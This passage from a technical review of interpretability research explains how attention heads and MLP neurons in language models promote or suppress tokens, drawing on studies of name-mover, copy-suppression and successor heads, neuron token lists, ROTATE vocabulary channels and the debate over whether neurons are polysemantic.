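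Output and weight readings both supported the view that the three helpful heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy the names they attend to. On real prompts, the heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 examples. For the weight reading, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and multiplied it by W_OV and W_U. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

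Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, the attended name appeared in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. They called the pair negative name movers and speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

The full circuit contains 26 heads. Three are name movers, two are negative heads, and eight are backup heads, which matter mainly when researchers disable the name movers. The other 13 write no name to the output. They are two previous-token heads, three duplicate-token heads, four induction heads and four "S-inhibition" heads. Together they detect that "John" has occurred twice and turn the name movers' attention away from it.

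Wang and colleagues studied what the S-inhibition heads pass on by substituting their outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference came close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and "name" is 0 if the sentence uses unrelated names. Most of the effect came from information about where the repeated name first stood, not about which name it was. No token in the vocabulary stands for such a location, so a token list for one of these heads would miss its main contribution.

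Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of how the circuit detects repetition to construct prompts that mislead the model. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final clause makes both names occur twice. This raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The circuit on its own reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. However, removing certain sets of heads, identified through a deliberate search, affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the account is incomplete.

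The task has since become a standard benchmark for circuit analysis, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the 2022 map as a blueprint but objects that it never explained what the underlying computations mean. The paper splits each head's weights into smaller parts and studies those rather than whole heads.

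### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues studied the negative heads mainly on one kind of sentence. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and L10H7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

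In the OV table, 84.70% of tokens are among the ten that the head would lower most when attending to them. McDougall and colleagues then checked the table against real text. When L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The close agreement matters because the table assumes full attention to a position that holds information about only one token, and real text rarely meets those conditions.

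They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this description captures. Their method keeps only the parts of L10H7 that the description mentions:

1. From the vector that the head writes for each attended token, keep only the part along that token's own unembedding vector, and only if it is negative.
2. Among the attended tokens, keep the contributions of the 5% that the logit lens ranks as the most likely next tokens, and replace the others with averages.
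3. Compare the resulting predictions with the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The effect was measured on a scale from 0%, with the head's whole direct contribution replaced by its average, to 100%, with the model unaltered. The stripped-down head retained 76.9% of the effect, and the head with only the first restriction retained 81.1%. One number per attended token, the amount by which the head lowers that token's logit, therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

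It is less clear why models develop such heads. L10H7 spreads out the output distribution, whereas most heads concentrate it, which is consistent with hedging. McDougall and colleagues also suggested that the head corrects crude copying by earlier layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training and found that writing the repeated name was already harmful when performance was lowest, and that suppression developed later.

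That study identified one suppressing head in each fully trained model by replacing heads with their averages. The three heads placed an average of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527 of their attention on the repeated name, in order of model size. Such heads therefore also occur outside GPT-2, although McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models they tested. Within GPT-2, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) supports the broad interpretation of L10H7. The evidence suggests that the head suppresses copies in general, whether the copied statement is true or false. An earlier account had credited it with suppressing false statements in particular.

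### Suppression and lists of top tokens

A list of a head's highest-scoring tokens can hide suppression. Suppose a head lowers the logit for "love" by 3 and leaves all other logits unchanged. After centring, the other 50,256 tokens share the same tiny positive score, so in practice small irregularities decide which of them appear at the top. A labeller who sees only the top ten would find unrelated tokens and conclude that the head does nothing, although the lowest-scoring token, "love", shows what it does.

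A head that lowers a token's logit can have a large effect. If "love" and "war" start with equal logits and share all the probability, lowering "love" by 3 raises the probability of "war" from 50% to 95%. The head's raw score for "war", the correct token, is close to zero, but it changes the logit difference by the full 3. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that look only for components that help with a task can miss negative components and so misdescribe the model. Reading both the top and bottom of the token list, or repeating the reading with the sign reversed, avoids this error.

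Some tasks consist mostly of ruling out options. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles, in which each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The model solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell. Many heads in its middle layers attend mainly to certain rows, columns or boxes.

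Kniazev and Fijalkow projected the heads' outputs through the unembedding matrix on 6,400 puzzles. On average, one head that covers three columns lowered the logits of digits already present in a column and raised those of digits still missing. Heads that cover rows and boxes showed the same pattern.

Kniazev and Fijalkow then tested three heads by replacing each one's output, at the marker that ends the clues, with its average over 1,280 other puzzles. If a head suppresses illegal placements, replacing its output should raise the logits of those placements, but only in the region the head covers. As a control, they measured the same change in a region of the same type that the head doesn't specialise in.

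| Head | Region it covers | Change in illegal placements' logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

All three heads behaved as their readings predicted. Later layers could respond to the replacement, so the test covers more than the heads' direct contributions. Sudoku suits the logit lens unusually well because every fact these heads act on, such as "no second 7 in this column", corresponds to a definite set of output tokens. English has no token for most of what a language model computes. Kniazev and Fijalkow examined only one small model and did not explain how the heads come to attend to the right cells.

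### Successor heads

Other heads write a token related to the one they attend to. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that write the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "second" after "first". They collected eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters, and read the effective OV circuit of every head. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it scores "Tuesday" above every other day. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens.

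Researchers found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which made these heads an early example of a readable component that recurs across architectures. The test is lenient in one respect, since it compares "Tuesday" only with other days, not with the rest of the vocabulary.

The same tables show that when a successor head attends to an item, it tends to score later items in the sequence above earlier ones, a bias that nobody had built into the test. Given "third", for example, it scores both "fourth" and "seventh" above "first".

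To find out what the heads respond to, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which approximates vectors as combinations of a few learned directions, on the output of the first MLP block. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share their most important direction. Multiplying one of these directions by W_OV and W_U raised the logits of numbers ending in the next digit. Replacing the direction for 5 with the direction for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". The explanation is only partial, because the directions don't reproduce the bias towards later items and this kind of editing failed for days and letters.

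Gould and colleagues found that predicting successors accounted for 38.2% of the loss reduction they attributed to Pythia-1.4B's successor head on ordinary text. The head also completes acronyms, which a table limited to ordered sequences would not show.

### Labelling heads from their weights

These studies each started from one task or one suspected function. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended weight reading to every head in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B. They assembled pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as country and capital, word and first letter, or verb and past tense. For each head and relation, they calculated the share of pairs in which the second token ranked among the top-scoring tokens in the first token's part of the OV table. The cutoff was usually the top 10, or the top 25 in the Llama models,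 which have larger vocabularies.

Elhelo and Geva say that a head implements a relation if it gets at least 15% of the relation's examples right, so a "capital city" head may fail for most countries. Chance matches rarely reach this threshold. In five of the models, no random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights reached it. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

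Elhelo and Geva also checked the tables against output readings on short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two was 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when each head attended only to the token in question. Some correlations were considerably lower with normal attention. The one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36, probably because some heads do different things in different contexts.

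Elhelo and Geva ran a stronger test by removing heads. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capital cities fell from 97% to zero when they removed the heads identified from the tables, but only to 95% when they removed the same number of random heads. Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Accuracy on naming the year after a given year fell from 92% to zero, which supports the earlier work on successor heads. These tests could remove up to 150 heads at a time, so they show that the selected heads matter as a group but don't show that each one has the right label.

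The method recovered the name movers and negative name movers of the indirect-object circuit. It also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small that copy names, suppress names, or map countries to their capitals. A circuit for one task can therefore leave out heads that are capable of the same operation but inactive in that task.

Any fixed list of relations will miss functions that nobody thought to include, so Elhelo and Geva also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe heads without such a list. For each head, they chose the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV lengthens most relative to their original length, because choosing by the highest scores in the head's table would favour tokens with long embeddings. They listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token, then prompted GPT-4o to find a pattern, with the option of answering that there was none.

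GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share per layer was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The patterns included capitalising words, completing fragments such as "inhib", and moving from a day to a month or a month to a year. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether a pattern was present, so the 62% is approximate.

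The undescribed 38% may still have a function. The automatic labelling used only top tokens, so it could miss heads that suppress tokens. Elhelo and Geva detected suppression in the relation test by reversing the signs, but they didn't do this in the automatic labelling. Of the heads that matched one of the 20 relations, 20% to 36%, depending on the model, suppressed at least one relation. In GPT-2 XL, 71 heads promoted copies of names and 23 suppressed them. A table of single tokens would also miss heads that handle positions or phrases longer than one token.

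Some newer methods compare heads' weights without translating them into tokens. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how similar heads' OV matrices are, giving more weight to directions in which real data varies. It reports weak evidence that heads read from separate parts of the residual stream but write to parts that overlap somewhat more. This kind of comparison can find similarities between heads even when their token lists are unreadable, but it doesn't show what the heads write.

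### Head Pursuit

Output readings can also cover many texts at once. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, approximated a head's outputs on a whole set of prompts as combinations of a few unembedding vectors. Their procedure, a form of matching pursuit from signal processing, builds the list of tokens one at a time:

1. Take the dot product of each token's unembedding vector with the head's output on every prompt, and choose the token with the largest total absolute value.
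2. Find the combination of the tokens chosen so far that best fits the outputs.
3. Subtract this fit from the outputs, and repeat the search on what remains.

The logit lens corresponds to a single step of this procedure on a single example. It ranks all tokens against the same vector, so near-duplicates can fill the top of the list. The full procedure subtracts the fit after each choice, so the next token has to account for something the earlier tokens did not.

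Basile and colleagues applied this method to Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads, using questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They first averaged each head's output over all the tokens in a question. One head's list began with "COVID", "Soviet" and "Obama", another's began with "British", "American" and "European", and a third list consisted of months. The plain logit lens produced noisier and more repetitive lists in the same setting.

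To find heads for a given topic, they restricted the tokens to a list of relevant words and ranked heads by the share of variance in their outputs that these words could explain. They tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. With eight heads reversed, Mistral-7B became noticeably worse at questions whose answer was a country, while its other answers declined more slowly. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit-lens score for country names damaged both groups of answers equally, probably because the average score rises with the length of a head's output vector, so heads with large outputs on every topic also rank highly.

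The advantage was less consistent when Basile and colleagues tried to reduce toxic text. Reversing 32 heads chosen with their method cut the number of toxic responses on two sets of prompts to 66% and 49% of the original, compared with 71% and 68% for heads chosen with the logit lens. With only eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better on one of the sets. Their method also works on models that process images. For these models, *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) combines the weights of text-reading heads into a matrix that improves on the logit lens.

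Like the Sudoku tests, these experiments include effects through later layers, so they don't isolate the heads' direct contributions. The ranking also ignores sign because its first step adds up absolute values, so a head that consistently lowers the scores of country names can rank as high as one that raises them. The fitted coefficients distinguish the two cases, but the token list alone does not.

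## What MLP blocks and their neurons write

An MLP neuron has a single output vector, and the text affects only how much of it the neuron adds and with which sign, whereas an attention head can write many different vectors depending on where it attends. Neurons are therefore the simplest components to read, but a model has many of them, and their contributions overlap.

### A sum of fixed vectors

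Apart from biases, an MLP block's output is the sum of mᵢoᵢ over its neurons, where mᵢ is neuron i's activation and oᵢ is its output vector. Projecting the whole sum through W_U shows the block's net effect on one text. Projecting oᵢ alone shows which tokens' logits the neuron can raise or lower on any text, but not whether the neuron is ever active. Projecting mᵢoᵢ gives the size and sign of the neuron's contribution on a particular text.

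Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that such a contribution rescales the tokens' probabilities, because softmax exponentiates the logits. Suppose a neuron's vector scores "coffee" 0.5 higher than "the" after division by the frozen scale. An activation of 2 then multiplies the odds of "coffee" against "the" by e¹, or about 2.7.

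### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

In GPT-2, the non-linear function in the MLP block never returns a value below about −0.17, so a neuron adds its vector or does almost nothing. The gated neurons of Llama, Gemma and OLMo behave differently. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a 2025 paper of that title, describes the most common design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

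activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the normalised residual stream that enters the block, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Swish returns roughly z when z is large and positive, and never falls below about −0.28. The gate is "open" when w_gate · x is positive. A few invented inputs show the possible signs:

| w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
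| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as w_in · x and can be large in either direction. At an activation of −5.7, the neuron adds −5.7 times its output vector. Some neurons act mainly through negative activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" only when its activation is negative. Anyone who read the top of such a neuron's token list and assumed a positive activation would get its function backwards.

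A token list also doesn't show how a neuron's output relates to its input. The 2025 paper on gated neurons sorts neurons into six classes by comparing the directions of their output and input vectors. "Depletion" neurons, for example, remove the direction of their gate vector from the residual stream. A list of tokens whose logits a neuron lowers is more informative if we also know that the neuron is removing the direction that activated it.

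### How readable are output vectors?

Geva and colleagues tested whether the top tokens of a neuron's output vector have anything in common. They used GPT-2 Small and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 120 in GPT-2 and 160 in WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. The students described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with "names" as a third option for WikiLM.

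One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another neuron's list consisted of "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words. For comparison, the annotators also labelled ten random vectors whose entries had the same mean and spread as those of real ones, and ten outputs of whole MLP blocks per layer. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern.

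| Vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron output vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole block outputs | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Whole block outputs, counting common words and punctuation as a pattern | 46% | 39.4% |

These figures are shares of tokens, not of neurons. In GPT-2, about 11 of the 30 tokens on an average list fitted some pattern, against about 5 for a random vector. Geva and colleagues think their figures are underestimates, because the tokens appear without context and some patterns take specialist knowledge to recognise. Annotating one vector took 8.5 minutes on average.

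The comparison with random vectors is more convincing when broken down by type of pattern. In WikiLM, every pattern that annotators found in random vectors consisted of names, which make up much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, they assigned semantic patterns to 4% of the tokens of random vectors and 24.9% of those of real vectors. However, ten random vectors are a small sample, and they are a weaker baseline than rotated copies of real neurons would be.

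Geva and colleagues also used the lists to change GPT-2's behaviour. In under five minutes, they picked ten neurons whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the toxic share only to 46.9%. When an automatic toxicity score selected the neurons instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. The token lists therefore helped predict what the neurons would do, but the result depended heavily on which neurons were selected. The measured changes also include the neurons' effects through later layers.

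### Promotion and suppression

A token can become the model's top prediction because neurons raise its score or because they lower its competitors' scores. To find out which happens more, Geva and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through WikiLM and GPT-2 Medium. They examined blocks after which the model's eventual prediction took first place and kept it, and blocks after which the leading token lost first place. In each case, they took the ten largest contributions, measured by |m| times the length of the output vector, and recorded the score each gave to that token.

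In GPT-2 Medium, tokens that took the lead received a mean score of 1.3 and a highest score of 8.5. Tokens that lost the lead received a mean of 0.1, with highest and lowest scores of nearly equal size (4.0 and −3.6). Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks work mainly by promotion, so a leading token usually loses its place because others overtake it. Their measurements covered only ten neurons per block, so they would miss suppression by many small contributions. Geva and colleagues also found strong negative scores for the leading token in the last few layers.

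*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined all neurons in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting points, and found that suppression in the final layers is systematic. It counted a neuron as universal if its activations over 100 million tokens closely matched those of some neuron in each of the other copies, after subtracting the match expected from randomly rotated neurons. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy were universal. In the later layers, nearly all of these belonged to the types described earlier: prediction neurons, which raise a small set of tokens; suppression neurons, which lower a small set; and partition neurons, which split the vocabulary in two.

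The study then computed kurtosis and skew for every neuron, universal or not. From about the middle of the model, prediction neurons became steadily more common. Near the very end, the balance shifted abruptly towards suppression neurons. All five copies showed this pattern, as did five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* therefore revises the conclusion about promotion to say that late MLP blocks build predictions by both promoting and suppressing sets of tokens.

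A suppression neuron's token list doesn't show when the neuron activates. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for instance, activates far more often when the next token is a year. It may activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from becoming overconfident. A contribution that lowers "1970" may therefore mean that the model is close to predicting a year, so we should check the total score before concluding that the model is unlikely to predict one.

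*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early and mostly remained universal, particularly in the deeper layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, which shows that they matter as a group but doesn't test individual token lists.

### When late components lower the right answer

Suppression can also coincide with errors. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families how many times a letter occurs in a word. When the correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while LLaMA3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three.

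Linear probes could still recover the count from the models' internal vectors. At the last token of the word, they did so with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including on words absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream before and after each attention and MLP block to see where the models went wrong. They used about 100 prompts that the model answered incorrectly and tracked the probability of its final answer minus the probability of the correct one. They counted an increase in this gap across a block as suppression.

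| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last layer, MLP | about 4% | negligible |
| Last layer, attention | about 9% | about 0.2% |
| Last layer, MLP | about 8% | about 7.5% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that late components override a correct answer the model has already computed, but the measurement alone doesn't establish this. On a prompt that the model gets wrong, the gap must be positive at the end, so it has to grow somewhere. If the intermediate distributions are fairly flat, it will grow most in the layers that sharpen the prediction, even if no earlier layer favoured the correct count. The probes don't establish an override either, because a classifier can pick up information the model doesn't use.

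Activation patching provided some independent support for a suppressing role for one final-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B. When the head's output was replaced with its output from a prompt where the count was correct, the model's preference for that count fell by 10% to 15% of the original difference between the two prompts. The evidence against the MLP blocks, however, comes mainly from the lens. Projecting each MLP block's own output, with the final scale frozen, would show whether the block lowers the correct count's logit or only raises the wrong one's, which the change in the gap between them cannot show.

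### Why a block and its neurons can read differently

In the 2022 study, the outputs of whole MLP blocks showed patterns other than common words less often than random vectors did. Each output is a sum of neuron vectors that were far more readable individually, and adding them together can explain why the output was less readable.

Suppose one neuron raises "coffee" by 3, while 2,000 others each give every token an independent random score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of scores, so the random total for each token has a standard deviation of about 2.2. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the highest random total would be around 9.5. "Coffee" is therefore probably far from the top of the block's list, even though it is at the top of its own neuron's list.

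Shared tendencies add up even faster. If 500 neurons each raise the score of "the" by 0.02, together they raise it by 10, although "the" might not appear on any of their individual lists. This could be why common words and punctuation made up most of the patterns that annotators found in block outputs. A few very large contributions can have a similar effect. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores to a small group of neurons, 1.7% of those in GPT-2 Medium and 1.1% in WikiLM. Some promote common words, and others, in the upper layers, promote generally unlikely tokens. In WikiLM's last two layers, fewer than 4% of the tokens on the block lists fitted a pattern.

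*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports that universal neurons, which are usually interpretable, tend to have larger weights than others in their layer. But a large neuron with a clear token list may still have little effect on the prediction, because another neuron may write almost the opposite vector. If one neuron raises the logit for "coffee" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, both have readable lists, but together they leave that logit unchanged.

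Conversely, a block can strongly favour tokens that none of its neurons strongly favours. Suppose that 400 neurons each raise year tokens by 0.01 and otherwise give tokens random scores with a standard deviation of 0.03. Years won't stand out in any single neuron's list, where the highest random score is about 0.13. Summed over all 400 neurons, years gain 4 while the highest random total is about 2.5, so years lead the block's list. Nguyễn found this on a small scale for "7+2=", where no neuron strongly favoured "9" but the block as a whole did.

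*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* proposes that models routinely combine neurons in this way. Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same set of tokens, and if their errors are partly independent, their total gives a better estimate than any one of them. A block's readability is therefore a poor guide to its importance. For a specific prediction, the logit difference the whole block adds is the safest summary of its direct effect, and lists of its largest neurons help explain where that difference comes from.

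### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

A single neuron's output vector can also be a mixture. If it points partly towards several groups of tokens, its list may show only the strongest group or a jumble of all of them. In April 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues introduced a method called ROTATE that looks for these groups using only the model's weights. It relies on their observation that neurons linked to single concepts tend to have token scores with high kurtosis. For a neuron's weight vector w, the method works as follows:

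1. Start with a random vector h and reflect w to get v = w − 2(w · h)h / ‖h‖². The reflection changes the direction of w but not its length.
2. Adjust h to minimise −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w), where K is the kurtosis of v's token scores minus 3. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the cosine term keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them.
3. Save the resulting v as a "vocabulary channel".
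4. Mask the tokens with the most extreme scores and start again, so that the next search has to find a different group.

Avrahamy and colleagues repeated this 50 times for each vector. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps a channel close to its neuron. Without masking, the search kept finding the same direction, and 20 rounds accounted for only 19% of the length of w, compared with 78% with masking. Different random starts gave similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

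The channels contain tokens that the logit lens would not show. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma-2-2B-it, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens fell outside the top 200 of the plain projection. Their median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, close to the median for randomly chosen tokens.

An active neuron always adds its whole output vector, so its direct effect on a token's logit is the whole vector's score for that token. "Coffee" may be the top token for one channel of that vector even if the neuron barely changes the logit for "coffee". It is therefore better to treat output channels as parts of the vector that later components might respond to than as a list of direct effects.

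### Tests of the channels

To test channels in gate vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that most strongly activated each neuron from a sample of 2 million tokens. They matched each example to the channel most closely aligned with its residual stream, then removed one channel at a time from the gate vector. Removing the matching channel drove the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. The channels therefore correspond to separate kinds of input that activate the neuron.

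Output vectors needed a different test, because all their channels act together. Avrahamy and colleagues replaced a token with the vector in a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given, then counted how many of a channel's top 50 tokens appeared in the generated text. Removing that channel from the vector reduced their frequency by 87% to 90%, while removing another channel of the same neuron increased it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. To get sensible text, they had to scale the vectors up by factors of up to 400. The test shows that the model can decode separate concepts from the vector, but not that the neuron promotes those concepts during normal use.

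In another test, a language model chose which of five descriptions best explained why a neuron had activated on a given text. One described the neuron's best-matching channel, and the other four came from other neurons. The model chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and 36% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders.

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model compared these with descriptions from two existing methods and judged which better explained particular activations. The channel-based descriptions won two to three times as often as the alternatives overall. Their advantage over the best method based on activating texts was largest for moderately strong activations, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations,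 they nearly tied with a method that combines activating texts and plain token lists.

These comparisons covered only the Llama model and used channels from the neurons' two input vectors. They are evidence about what activates a neuron, but provide little evidence about how well ROTATE identifies what the neuron writes. The descriptions also weren't based on weights alone, because the model that wrote them was given some texts that activate the neurons.

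One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it shows why the separation can help with gated neurons. It activates positively on code and technical text about negation or plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its output channels include "negative" and "positive", closing brackets, "wasn't" and "didn't", and words for "until" in several languages. The method uses skew to assign these channels to the two signs. Positive activations promote the polarity words, while negative ones promote the contractions and the words for "until". A single list of top tokens would suggest the neuron has only one of these functions.

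ROTATE only finds directions that line up with the vocabulary. It would miss, for example, what entropy neurons and position-tracking neurons do. It is also much slower than a plain projection. Processing all the neurons in one layer on an H100 GPU takes about 3.8 hours for Gemma-2-2B-it and 6.7 hours for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Do neurons have unrelated meanings?

ROTATE starts from the common view that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Earlier work found good evidence for it, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this view with evidence from Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job. About 7% have two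 related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons gradually extending what they respond to during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of texts might consider them unrelated. Other mixtures make sense once we know what comes next in the text. A neuron associated with the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated texts, but in many of those cases it activated just before "boat". The tool that flagged these cases used only the preceding text. A component reading can help here, since a neuron may respond to texts with little in common because they lead to the same next token.

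The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like Cammarata, they work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

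Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's important activations by which earlier neurons drove them and which later neurons used the output. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers therefore define a neuron's role by its place in the computation, and treat similarity between the activating texts as secondary. By this standard, a neuron that responds to two different topics can still have one function. They nevertheless found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

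They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, replacing the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The simulation is the stronger result, because telling an activating passage from random text is fairly easy. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

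These tests mostly measure when a neuron activates, so its output must still be read to find what it writes. The tests do make a neuron's token list easier to interpret, because a neuron with one dominant role needs only one explanation that fits both its inputs and its outputs. Shone and Dunlap examined outputs more directly and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also used neurons to reproduce the results of an earlier case study based on learned features.

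Whether neurons look sparse depends on whether one counts the share a model needs or the number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neuron activations a model has to keep, starting with the strongest, for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, the share tended to fall with model size, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000.

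Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also left out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

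Neurons can thus have narrow functions even when a prediction depends on a very large number of them. So a short list of the largest neurons may be easy to understand but leave out much of what the block contributes.

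## Early and middle layers, and lenses that translate them

Every reading described so far multiplies a component's output by W_U, which the model applies only after its last layer. The output of a head in layer 3 need not be in a form suited to W_U, because many later layers process it first. If it isn't, the logit lens can turn a meaningful vector into a list of unrelated tokens.

### A meaningful vector with the wrong tokens

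A hypothetical model has a residual stream with two entries and no normalisation. The column of W_U for "Paris" is (1, 0), and the column for "Rome" is (0, 1). On a question about France, an early head writes (0, 2). A later MLP block swaps the two entries by adding (x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂) to any input (x₁, x₂). If we ignore the embedding, the block adds (2, −2) to the head's output, so the final vector is (2, 0) and the model answers "Paris".

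The logit lens shows the head promoting "Rome". This is arithmetically correct, since the head directly contributes 2 to "Rome", the block contributes −2 to "Rome" and 2 to "Paris", and these sum to the right logits. But the second entry stands for Paris until the block has run, so "Rome" is the wrong label for what the head wrote. In a real model, with hundreds of entries and tens of thousands of tokens, the columns nearest to the head's output would probably be a jumble rather than one plausible wrong answer.

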